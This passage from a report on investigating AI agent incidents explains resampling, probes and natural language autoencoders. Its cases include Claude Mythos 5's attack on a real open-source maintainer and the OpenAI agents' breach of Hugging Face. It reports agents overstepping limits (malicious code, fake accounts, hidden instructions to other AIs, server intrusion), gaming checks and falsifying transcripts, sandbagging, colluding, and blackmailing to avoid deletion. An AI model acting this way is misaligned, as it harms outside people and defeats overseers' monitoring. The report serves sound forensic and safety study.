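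OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied the same two abilities at different stages of model development. Better base models and some architecture changes improved unwritten reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase a model's control over what it writes. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies, but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

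Both abilities affect what an investigator can infer when an agent's reasoning doesn't mention a motive, though neither proves that a particular agent hid anything. A model may be unable to plan a long, complicated attack without writing, so its reasoning will probably contain traces of the plan. Choosing the refund policy that ends a conversation sooner takes one simple comparison, which a model could easily make without writing anything, so the shop could learn little about that choice from innocent-looking reasoning.

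Reasoning may also depend on who the model thinks will read it. OpenAI found that agents wrote much less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching, 凤凰网 reports. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote during an AISI test that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought. But when OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with the records of their own runs, their reasoning remained transparent. An open statement of a bad motive is better evidence than the lack of such a statement, but an investigator still has to check whether the stated motive affected what the agent did.

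### Measuring the effect of a sentence

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) check this by resampling. They restart the model partway through its reasoning and let it write the rest again. This resembles replaying actions, but the restart can come between two sentences of the reasoning.

Suppose the refund agent has found both policies and writes, "A full refund will end this conversation sooner." The shop lets it continue 100 times from just after that sentence, and it pays $120 in 80 of them. The shop then restarts it 100 times from just before the sentence, so that it writes a new one:

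- In 60 restarts, the new sentence means the same as the old one, and 48 of these (80%) end with a payment of $120.
- In the other 40, the agent writes something different, and only 10 of these (25%) end with a payment of $120.

The sentence therefore goes with a rise from 25% to 80%. If the shop had counted all 100 restarts, the comparison would have been between 58% and 80%, which understates the effect because most of the restarts contained the same thought. Bogdan and colleagues avoid this by discarding replacements that a language-processing tool rates as too similar to the original. They express the remaining difference as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the chances of every possible outcome *a*:

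$$\text{importance} = \sum_a p_{\text{without}}(a)\,\ln\frac{p_{\text{without}}(a)}{p_{\text{with}}(a)}$$

The score here is 0.25 × ln(0.25/0.80) + 0.75 × ln(0.75/0.20), or about 0.70. A sentence that made no difference would score 0. Counting all 100 restarts would have given 0.13.

Bogdan and colleagues applied the method to one fairly small model and ten difficult maths problems, with one correct and one incorrect solution to each, averaging 144 sentences. Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt about earlier work mattered more than calculations. An older method, which interrupts the model and forces an immediate answer, had ranked calculations higher. But a calculation may change the immediate answer even when the model's plan had already made that calculation inevitable. The results of two other methods, based on which earlier sentences the model attends to, correlated only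 weakly with those from resampling (about 0.2).

Macar and colleagues later applied resampling to a scenario in which models blackmailed people who were about to delete them. According to *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, sentences about self-preservation had a negligible effect on how often the models blackmailed anyone. A reader of the transcript would probably have taken those sentences for the motive. In a similar scenario, Hopman and colleagues removed an instruction to consider what the situation meant for the model's ability to pursue its goals, and Claude Opus 4.1's blackmail rate fell from 86% to 18%.

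A sentence may have no measurable effect because the model had already chosen the action without writing it down, or because the model would soon have written the same thought in other words. A sentence that affects the outcome can still be false. If an agent writes that a customer is fictional and then overcharges them, resampling can show that the claim affected the overcharging, but not whether the agent had good grounds for the claim.

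### Testing rival explanations

Model forensics is the investigation of why a model took a concerning action. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* recommends reading many runs to collect possible explanations, then testing what each one predicts by changing the prompt or the environment. Investigators need the agent's reasoning at the reading stage because, even with a tool that could answer any yes-or-no question about the agent, they would still have to work out which questions to ask. A related paper, *Model Incrimination*, describes six environments built for practising this kind of investigation.

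For the refund agent that found both policies, four explanations lead to different predictions:

| Explanation | What the shop should find if it is right |
|---|---|
| Confusion: the agent took the old policy to be current | The error disappears when the old file is clearly marked as expired, and fresh copies sometimes pick the old policy too |
| Ambiguous instructions: "keep customers happy" seemed to outrank the policy | The error disappears when the shop states which comes first |
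| Belief that the situation is a test: the agent treated the money as unreal | The error rate changes with clues about whether the case is real |
| Knowing violation: the agent preferred the easier option | The error persists when the rules are clear, becomes rarer as the correct refund takes less effort, and fresh copies pick the current policy |

The agent's written reasoning can narrow this list. *AM-Bench* (2026) applies four yes-or-no questions to that reasoning, including whether the agent noticed the threat it faced and the opportunity to misbehave. An agent that never noticed the second policy can't have knowingly ignored it, but an agent may notice a policy without mentioning it.

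Researchers used this method to study a case involving the model Kimi K2 Thinking. They asked it to add an automatic check to a software library and then save its work. The check blocked the save because the library already contained many errors. Kimi could either fix them all or bypass the check against its instructions. It bypassed the check in 13% of runs. Its reasoning often included complaints that fixing the errors would be a lot of work.

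Kimi cheated less when there were fewer errors to fix, as would be expected if it was avoiding effort. When asked about the situation in the third person, it never advised leaving the errors alone, though it should sometimes have done so if it had mistakenly thought that was what it should do. The researchers concluded that Kimi really was avoiding effort.

They then tested whether Kimi knew that the developer would disapprove. They let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see, expecting an agent that knew to choose a narrow review more often after cheating. Kimi never did this, so they found no substantial evidence of misalignment. But they concede that Kimi might have suspected a test, misunderstood the choice, or been unwilling to cover up. The result is better evidence that Kimi wasn't trying to hide its cheating than that it didn't know the developer would disapprove, because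 an agent can knowingly break a rule without trying to hide it.

### Why Mythos 5 attacked a real developer

In July 2026, AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on. In 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to an unrelated open-source project, created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants with hidden instructions.

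Mythos 5 had called the people it targeted "personas", which suggested that it had mistaken them for characters in the exercise. If that explained the attack, Mythos 5 should have stopped once it had good evidence that the maintainer was real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this prediction at AISI:

1. They had the run condensed into a summary at the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code. Long runs use such summaries anyway.
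2. They replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones, and then added up to 16 edits suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise.
3. They let Mythos 5 continue from each version for up to 50 turns, with 25 attempts for each number of edits. Another model made up the tool results, so nothing reached the internet.
4. Separately, they gave Mythos 5 the same summaries and asked it whether the attack would harm a real person and whether it was out of scope.

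After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was harmful and out of scope. With all 16 edits, it still continued the attack or prepared to attack in every attempt. If it had simply been mistaken about the maintainer, the evidence that changed its answers should also have changed its actions.

The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and Mythos 5 continued in 3 of 25 attempts. They were concerned that it continued at all, but the drop from 25 to 3 suggests that unclear limits played some part. Mythos 5 usually obeyed an explicit prohibition, but didn't work out from the facts that the attack was forbidden.

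The agent's justifications suggest another explanation. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, the agent treated a CLAUDE.md file, which holds instructions for an AI coding assistant, as a sign of a simulation in about 90% of its answers. Many human programmers use such assistants, so the file doesn't show whether the environment is simulated. In some answers, the agent used circular reasoning, arguing that the maintainer must be part of the exercise because a responsible exercise would never direct anyone to attack a stranger. In another, it cited the year 2026 as evidence of a fake environment, although that was the actual year.

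Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Honest errors should sometimes support the opposite conclusion. Mythos 5 also made more of these invalid arguments than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain the pattern. The researchers call it motivated reasoning, probably aimed at completing the task. They suspect that training rewarded conclusions that let the model finish its work, but they had no access to the training data and call their evidence for this indirect.

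It is unclear whether Mythos 5 knew it was attacking a real person. A direct question draws attention to harm in a way that the task did not, and separate copies of the model answered it from a summary. The models that attacked explicitly considered real-world harm in their reasoning in only 11% to 57% of attacking runs, depending on the model. The results also depended on the wording of the question. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they said a real person would be harmed, but only three showed a clear gap between answers and actions when the question was simply whether the maintainer was real.

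The inconsistency may mean that training in good behaviour carries over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. It also makes it harder to define misalignment as knowingly violating the user's intent, because a model may not have one settled belief. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* raises the possibility that one part of a model drives an action while another registers that the action is wrong.

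Biased reasoning can also mislead anyone who accepts it at face value. Anthropic found that one of its monitors would probably have missed a similar incident involving Mythos 5, because the model's invalid arguments made its actions look legitimate.

### When the agent suspects a test

Järviniemi and colleagues next built 100 simulated hacking exercises to find out whether other models would do the same. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32% and Opus 4.8 in 8%. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 never did. In its reasoning, GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles for stopping short, while Opus 5.5 mostly cited harm or the limits of the exercise. If those reasons are accurate, GPT-5.5 might attack when an attack is easier, so its 0% is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's.

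Mythos 5's successors did much better, but they also suspected far more often that they were in an alignment test, which checks whether a model acts as its developers intend. AISI therefore can't tell whether they did better because training improved their behaviour or because they recognised the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree on this point.

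Asking a model afterwards whether it suspected a test doesn't reliably show whether it did. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in its reasoning in 2% of runs, but when the researchers later asked about the exercise's purpose, it identified the exercise as an alignment test in 45% of its answers. In some of those runs, it may have suspected a test without writing that down, or the question may have given it the idea.

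A better test is to change what the agent is told. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added the line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour" to a task that tempted models to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the result tentative, and it comes from a couple of days' work on one artificial task. Still, it shows how a model could look honest mainly in obvious tests.

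Recognising a test can also lead a model to misbehave. Gemini models have sometimes recognised that a test was looking for a particular bad action and taken it on purpose, as if playing along. In 89% of Järviniemi and colleagues' simulated runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote that its tool results were fabricated. It was right, so its attacks in those runs are harder to interpret, though they still broke the rules of the exercise.

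Test awareness is now common enough to affect most investigations of recent models. 凤凰网 reports that in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be under evaluation in 96% of runs. Anthropic's audit linked such awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, but cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little indication of whether the awareness made behaviour better or worse.

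Agents can also suspect a simulation during real work. OpenAI found such reasoning in 0.76% of its internal traffic. An agent's statement that nothing is real therefore doesn't establish that it was in a test, or that it had good reason to think so. Whether it had good reason depends partly on its instructions. In all four incidents in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, so they had a better excuse than Mythos 5 had in AISI's exercise.

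### The risk of explaining away an intention

Researchers who have looked closely at alarming behaviour have mostly found less sinister explanations. Besides the shutdown case described earlier, *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes how Claude Opus 4.5, in what looked like deception, invented search results to replace defamatory claims about Anthropic. The model had taken the claims for an attempt to manipulate it, and its training had taught it to ignore such attempts. DeepSeek R1 deliberately did badly on a maths test after reading a document that said a high score would have consequences for its deployment. It had often interpreted the document as an instruction to underperform.

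These cases justify caution before accusing a model of bad intent, but they don't show how often suspicious behavior has a benign explanation. They were chosen for the essay to illustrate such explanations, so it is unsurprising that all ten have one. Some of the explanations are also only partly reassuring. One is an "overzealous drive" to complete the user's goals, which can do as much damage as a hostile motive.

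An investigator who keeps changing the prompt may also find an innocent explanation for a deliberate violation. Suppose an agent knowingly breaks a rule, and each change has a 10% chance of stopping it for an unrelated reason. After ten different changes, there is a 65% chance that at least one will have stopped the agent, and the investigator could present whatever was changed that time as the cause of the violation.

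Even a change that reliably affects an agent's behaviour can leave its motive unclear. In one of the ten cases, Kimi K2 Thinking copied the answers to a practice set into a prompt it was supposed to improve. It stopped when it had to write down after each turn whether it was at risk of copying them. The essay attributes the original behaviour to poor judgement, but a model that knew it was cheating might also stop if it had to report on itself.

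The shutdown case has the same weakness. Clearer instructions ended the models' resistance, which is strong evidence against a drive to survive at any cost but weaker evidence against a mild preference for staying on, since an explicit order might override that preference. To separate such a preference from simple confusion, researchers could leave the order unclear and vary the consequences of shutdown. A model that resists only to finish its maths problems should stop resisting once they are done, while one that prefers to stay on might continue.

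Investigators are less likely to fool themselves if they write down what each explanation predicts before testing it, and include a change that shouldn't affect the result. They should also look for evidence with different weaknesses. For example, a model that suspects it is being tested could alter both its reasoning and its behaviour in a staged cover-up test, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it seems. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* advises against giving much weight to a failed prediction unless the same test has detected the motive in a model known to have it.

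The essay also proposes a way to measure whether forensic verdicts are correct. Researchers would create two models that take the same bad action, one knowingly and one by mistake, and check whether an investigator can tell them apart. In a rough version, one model has a secret instruction to send money to an email address that differs by one letter from the right one. The other pays the correct person, and the researchers then change the address to the wrong one throughout its records. Both transcripts then show a payment to the same wrong address, but only the first model intended this. The essay reports no success rate for this test.

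## What a model's internal states can add

A transcript may not show whether the refund agent missed the date on the old policy or noticed it and carried on. The model's internal states might help, because a model can process a date without mentioning it.

### Recomputing the states of a finished run

Developers seldom store internal states because they take up so much space. A model with 80 layers and 8,000 numbers per layer computes 640,000 numbers for each token (a word or part of a word). At two bytes per number, a run of 100,000 tokens would fill 128 gigabytes.

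An investigator can often compute them again. In most language models, the states at a given token depend only on the text up to that point and on the model's weights, the numbers that training has fixed. Chance affects which token the model picks next, but the transcript records which one it picked. The investigator therefore has the model process the recorded text without writing anything new. This recovers the states of the original run, apart from small rounding differences, whereas a replay produces a new run. It requires:

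- **The same weights.** Another version of the model would compute different states from the same text. Outsiders rarely have the weights of a hosted model. In the Hugging Face investigation, the outside investigators couldn't query the main model, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either, as Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, points out.
- **The full input.** This includes the system prompt and any summary that the scaffold had put in place of earlier messages.
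- **Matching software.** It has to divide the text into the same tokens and calculate with the same precision.

### Probes

A probe is a simple classifier that looks for one piece of information in the states. To test whether the agent had registered that the policy was out of date, the shop would:

1. Collect runs in which the agent opened a current policy and runs in which it opened an expired one.
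2. Recompute the states at the end of step 2, at one layer of the model.
3. Find the weights *w* and the constant *b* that best separate the two groups, where *x* is the list of numbers in the state:

$$\text{score} = w \cdot x + b$$

4. Check the probe on new runs, then apply it to the failed one.

If the probe works on new runs, the states contain something that differs between current and expired policies. That difference could just be the layout of the older files, so the shop should also test the probe on expired policies in the new layout and current ones in the old layout.

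Even when a probe reliably detects information in the agent's internal states, the agent may not have used it. The expiry date might be just as readable from those states when the agent pays $60 as when it pays $120, in which case registering the date wouldn't explain the difference.

### Turning states into text

A probe can detect only what someone trained it to detect. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which instead give an open-ended description of a model's internal state. In an NLA, one language model turns the state into text, and a second tries to reconstruct the state from that text alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the text has to carry information about the state. The researchers found that the descriptions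 read as plausible interpretations and became more informative over training.

But this training doesn't require every statement to be true. A description such as "the agent is reading a policy that expired in March" might allow a good reconstruction even if the month is wrong. Anthropic, where Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed the method, warns that NLAs can confabulate. An NLA's description can suggest what to investigate but is weak evidence on its own.

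Other tools return single words. Anthropic's template lens, or T-lens, measures how closely a model's internal state resembles its average state just before a given word in a large collection of text. A high score for "perhaps" suggests uncertainty even if the model never writes the word. The Jacobian lens reads out concepts represented in a model's middle layers, using an average over many positions in a text, some of which add mostly noise. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (October 2026) describes a version that filters out much of this noise and more reliably finds the concepts a model uses in its reasoning.

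### Changing a state

To show that a state influenced an action, an investigator must change the state and see whether the action changes. *The Why Behind the Action* (2026) gives the example of an agent that bypasses business rules to grant a refund because it has a memory of positive feedback for earlier refunds. Finding a trace of that memory in the agent's states wouldn't prove that it drove the decision. The investigator could weaken that part of the state, let the agent continue, and count how often it still grants the refund. As with replay, this test needs a placebo, such as a change of the same size in a random direction.

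Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reports preliminary findings from an experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model correctly answered all 129 two-option questions in a set. When the researchers added a statement that the user intended harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%. They traced the errors to a feature (a recognisable pattern in the model's internal states) that was associated with refusal and reduced the model's attention to the correct answer. Suppressing that one feature raised accuracy to 93%.

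This is good evidence that the feature can control the answer, but weaker evidence that it caused all of the original errors. A change can fix behaviour without reversing its cause, as correcting the refund at step 6 would. Researchers also can't assume that every readable feature has this much influence. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for May 2026 reports that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether changing it will affect behaviour.

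### Finding the failing step from a reader's states

If a model names the wrong step when asked where an agent failed, its internal states might still contain information about the right one. Wendy Zheng and colleagues tested this in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, using seven small open-weight models to read transcripts from Who&When. These models' internal states may help locate a mistake, but they can't show what information the failed agents' own states contained.

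The researchers recorded the reader's internal state at the last token of each step and labelled it by whether annotators had marked that step as the mistake. They trained a separate probe at each of two places in every layer. Each probe scored every step of a new transcript, and its prediction was the step with the highest score.

They also tried to get this information into the model's own answer, using a technique they call grafting. It relies on attention heads, the components that determine which earlier text a model draws on:

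1. Find up to five "locator" heads whose attention most often settles on the labelled step in the training transcripts.
2. Find up to five "writer" heads that contribute most to the step number the model gives as its answer.
3. On a new transcript, let the locators vote for a step, then change the writers' states to push the answer towards the winner.

These are the percentages of runs in which each method named the right step, taking the best of three prompts for each model:

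| Reader | Short runs: best prompt | Short runs: probe | Short runs: grafting | Long runs: best prompt | Long runs: probe | Long runs: grafting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 23.8% | 36.5% | 38.1% | 10.7% | 25.0% | 28.6% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 20.6% | 44.4% | 33.3% | 17.9% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen 7B | 14.3% | 47.6% | 30.2% | 7.1% | 28.6% | 10.7% |
| Llama 1B | 20.6% | 36.5% | 34.9% | 3.6% | 21.4% | 21.4% |
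| Llama 3B | 22.2% | 46.0% | 34.9% | 7.1% | 28.6% | 25.0% |
| Gemma 1B | 14.3% | 42.9% | 23.8% | 3.6% | 17.9% | 21.4% |
| Gemma 4B | 11.1% | 44.4% | 22.2% | 7.1% | 21.4% | 17.9% |

Probes and grafting beat the best prompt in every comparison. Zheng and colleagues call the difference between probing and prompting a "knows-but-won't-say gap", but the evidence does not fully support that name. Unlike the prompted models, the probes had learned from annotators' labels on other transcripts, and they may have partly learned where in a run the labels tend to fall. A model's states usually carry information about position, so a probe could favour early steps without detecting any mistake. Always naming the second step is right in about 26% of the short runs, which is more than any of the seven models got right with its best prompt.

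Position probably doesn't explain the whole result. If there were 63 short test runs, the Qwen 7B probe was right in 30 of them, with a 95% range of roughly 36% to 60%. On the long runs it was right in 8 of 28, with a range of 15% to 47%. The low end of that range is only just above the 13% accuracy of always choosing the best fixed step. A rule that also considered which component produced each step might do better than either fixed rule.

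The choice of layer may also have inflated the scores. Qwen 7B has 28 layers, which gives 56 probes to choose from, and the researchers don't explain how they picked the one they reported. If 56 unrelated probes were each right 35% of the time, the best of them would score about 49% on 63 runs by luck. Probes at neighbouring layers give similar answers, so the actual inflation would be smaller.

The researchers could test how much the probes rely on position by training a classifier only on each step's position and speaker. They could also retrain the probes after swapping labels between transcripts of similar length, which would keep the usual positions but break the link to the actual mistakes. They report neither check. Grafting needs the same checks, because a head that always attends to the second step could qualify as a locator. With both Gemma models, grafting did worse on the short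 runs than always naming the second step.

Asking a stronger model to read the record may be simpler if the goal is only to locate the mistake. Claude Opus 5 did slightly better than any of these probes on the short runs when the researchers just asked it to find the mistake.

### The states behind an attack

Anthropic has investigated a real incident by examining the internal states of the model involved. In one of the security exercises it disclosed in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and Mythos 5 used credentials that one of them leaked to get into a security company's database. The model kept writing that the internet was simulated, so Anthropic looked for signs that its internal states contradicted this.

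For 234 actions, Mythos 5's text explicitly called the environment simulated. In 44 of these (19%), the NLA descriptions indicated that it was real, although nothing in the surrounding text raised that possibility. At one point, Mythos 5 wrote that it was at a simulated Stripe checkout page, while the NLA described a real one. The T-lens gave a similar hint, with words such as "probably" and "perhaps" registering at 11.6% of token positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in a matched control.

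The control makes the T-lens result easier to interpret, but the difference is small. Anthropic gives no comparable NLA count from a run that really was simulated, so it is unclear how many of the 44 cases are false alarms. The word "real" is also ambiguous, since a description of a real Stripe page might mean only that the page looked and worked like Stripe's.

Anthropic also paused the recorded run at many points and asked Mythos 5 about its situation. In 2,430 answers, the model maintained that its actions were harmless and its environment was simulated. The NLA descriptions of 103 of these answers (4%) repeatedly suggested rationalisation, with phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic acknowledges that the NLA may simply have described the text, since the model was writing an argument that would allow it to continue.

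A second case includes a comparison that addresses this problem. An unreleased research model had broken into an outside organisation's systems during a similar exercise. Anthropic asked it whether it would go ahead if it knew for certain that its target was real. It said no in 225 of 300 answers, but in 210 of those it then carried on with the task, usually after arguing that the target was simulated. The NLA descriptions reliably indicated rationalisation in 10 of those 210 answers, and in none where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. But if the comparison used only the other 15 "no" answers, there would be about a 50% chance of finding none even if the descriptions indicated rationalisation at the same underlying rate in both groups.

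Anthropic calls the Mythos 5 readings inconclusive on their own and says it trusts written reasoning and answers to questions more, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. It also tested the model's behaviour by showing fresh copies of Mythos 5 the tool results one at a time. The copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems, but during the run the model had clearly treated new evidence as real in only 1% of its actions. The model could therefore recognise the evidence, but interpreted it differently in the middle of the task.

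The researchers then edited the transcript just before Mythos 5 committed to the PyPI plan, to make the internet look more real. In about 88% of continuations, up from 11%, the model now acknowledged that its target might be real, but it went ahead about as often as before. Only a line stating outright that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route. Even then, in 22% of continuations, it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

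If Mythos 5 had been certain all along that the internet was real, that line would have given it no new information. The results fit better with the model having doubted this and set the doubt aside, though the line may also have worked by removing an excuse. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest in its reasoning.

### Tests with a planted cause

Nobody has an independent record of what Mythos 5 believed, so its case can't show how accurate these tools are. Researchers can measure their accuracy better on models in which they have planted a hidden cause.

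In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, then asked four teams to investigate it without telling them what was wrong. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data all discovered the objective. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its replies, and didn't discover it. Since the successful teams had both the weights and the training data, the result doesn't show how much the internal states contributed.

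Sheshadri and colleagues compared tools more directly using AuditBench, the set of 56 models with hidden behaviours. They gave an automated investigator different tools and measured how often it identified the behaviour. Tools that examine internal states sometimes helped, but the investigator did best with tools that only prompted the model and read its replies. Some tools that produced useful evidence when tested alone did not improve the investigator's results, so such evidence is of limited use if the investigator can't interpret it.

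These tests may not predict success in real incidents. Training a model to have one hidden behaviour might leave clearer traces than ordinary training. The investigators also had to discover a general tendency, which they could test with as many prompts as they liked. Someone investigating an incident has to explain a particular action in a single long run.

The size and complexity of real agents' work have also been an obstacle. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models. In a passage Henry quotes, they said most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", which involve large models, complex environments and long chains of thought.

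Anthropic's interpretability team has since made a similar change, moving from fully explaining models' mechanisms to safety work that could have an effect within 18 months. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives the need to investigate incidents as one reason. Another is that models' written reasoning may become less informative, because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring that inspects internal states directly. His team does not yet consider such tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

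## A full investigation: the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

Wijk and colleagues investigated the Hugging Face attack using transcripts, messages between agents and conversations with OpenAI staff. They had no access to any model's internal states and couldn't rerun the model behind most of the activity. The case is therefore a good test of how much investigators can establish from records, and how much depends on the company that supplies them.

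### The attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models on ExploitGym, a collection of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent has to break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called the flag, as proof. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into that way.

OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and without internet access, but they all fetched software from one shared package repository. On 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a request for help in the repository. Other agents found the request and replied. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through the repository, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

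One agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the public internet on 10 July. The next day, agents began running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran commands on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system. OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were responsible, and it contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to a store of stolen credentials. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its response. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

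### Seven questions and their limits

OpenAI agreed on 29 July to an outside investigation by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The agreement covered seven questions. Six resembled questions that METR had already proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI asked for the one about the benchmark. The investigators call their answers preliminary:

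| Question | Answer in brief |
|---|---|
| Which models took part? | An unreleased research model (about 95% of the agents) and GPT-5.6 Sol (about 5%) |
| What instructions did the agents have? | Solve ExploitGym tasks using only the specified weakness |
| What did they do, and in what order? | Message board on 8 July, credentials on 10 July, break-in on 11 July; most agents stopped on 12 July |
| What was their reasoning? | Most wanted information about the scoring program, and they knew the attack was outside their task |
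| Did they conceal their actions? | They tried to fool automated checks, with little sign of trying to deceive people |
| Did they collaborate? | Extensively, even in experiments that risked their own tasks |
| Did the benchmark contribute? | Yes, mainly because many tasks were impossible as set |

The agreement left out whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its response and the full extent of the security damage. The period under investigation ran from 26 June to 13 July, so the investigators didn't examine the message boards that agents had used during training since May, or the agents' takeover of part of OpenAI's infrastructure by 19 July.

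These limits excluded most of the system factors, such as training and safeguards, so readers depend on OpenAI for those. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that serious forms of unauthorised communication and attempts to probe the surrounding infrastructure became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. It also reports a test in which OpenAI's production scaffold and system prompt cut the tendency to compromise infrastructure more than 100-fold. That suggests the test set-up mattered a great deal, but OpenAI doesn't name the model it tested. OpenAI says that outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, validated key findings, but Wijk and colleagues had no mandate to check OpenAI's report.

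Human decisions were also out of scope. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and OpenAI's staff traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the repository as a message board. The on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop the run. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists this period among several missed warnings. If stopping the evaluation would have made the later attack less likely, the decision to continue was a causal factor that no transcript of the attack would show.

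### How the evidence changed the findings

The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. On the first visit, at the end of July, they started with about 80 transcripts. OpenAI added about 200 more and, late on the last day, a full copy of the message board. The board had 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files that agents had split up to fit.

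OpenAI had chosen these transcripts, about 285 of them, by searching for signs of intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. This was a sensible way to find attackers, but it was poorly suited to learning what led up to the attack or how many agents saw it and stayed away. In their first draft, submitted on 1 August, the investigators said they couldn't draw confident conclusions.

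On the second visit, they measured how much of the attack was missing from their transcripts. They took 100 random messages from the board, of which 15 concerned the attack, and found the writers of only three of those 15 in the transcripts. A more thorough search by OpenAI found six. OpenAI also searched for the writers of about 300 messages clearly about the attack, and traced 25% of the messages. The 285 transcripts therefore covered a minority of the attack, even though OpenAI had selected them for signs of it.

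OpenAI used a simpler rule to choose transcripts for the third visit, in mid-August. It supplied all 1,196 transcripts from the two models' ExploitGym runs between 7 and 13 July that contained the message board's address. Together with the earlier set, these made about 1,300 distinct transcripts.

Wijk and colleagues could now see who had written and read each message, and its meaning often depended on this. "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage of some joint project, was the name of an agent that had organised much of the work. It sent roughly a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. They also found that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts, which an earlier search for deception had missed.

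The fuller set also let investigators calculate the share of agents that took part. Of the 533 agents active on the board when the attack took off, more than 90% joined in. A set of transcripts selected for signs of intrusion would have exaggerated that share by leaving out agents that did not join.

Even the fuller set covers only agents that reached the board, and OpenAI had launched tens of thousands. To explain why some got there, investigators have to compare them with the rest. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that a model had solved. This is strong evidence that hopeless tasks contributed. But agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to join the board, and the comparison doesn't show how much each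 factor mattered.

### Answers or the scoring program

Wijk and colleagues concluded that most of the agents carried out the attack to find out how they would be scored, not to steal the answers. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any task, so they didn't need to steal it. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and inferred that a scoring program would check their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the specified weakness. They hoped that records of other runs on Hugging Face would show them how the scoring worked and how to fool it.

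The agents were wrong about the scoring. OpenAI's version didn't check how an agent had obtained the flag, so they could have submitted their calculated flags for full marks. Their false belief, recorded in their written reasoning, explains why they kept attacking when they already had the answers. An investigator who saw only their actions would struggle to explain this.

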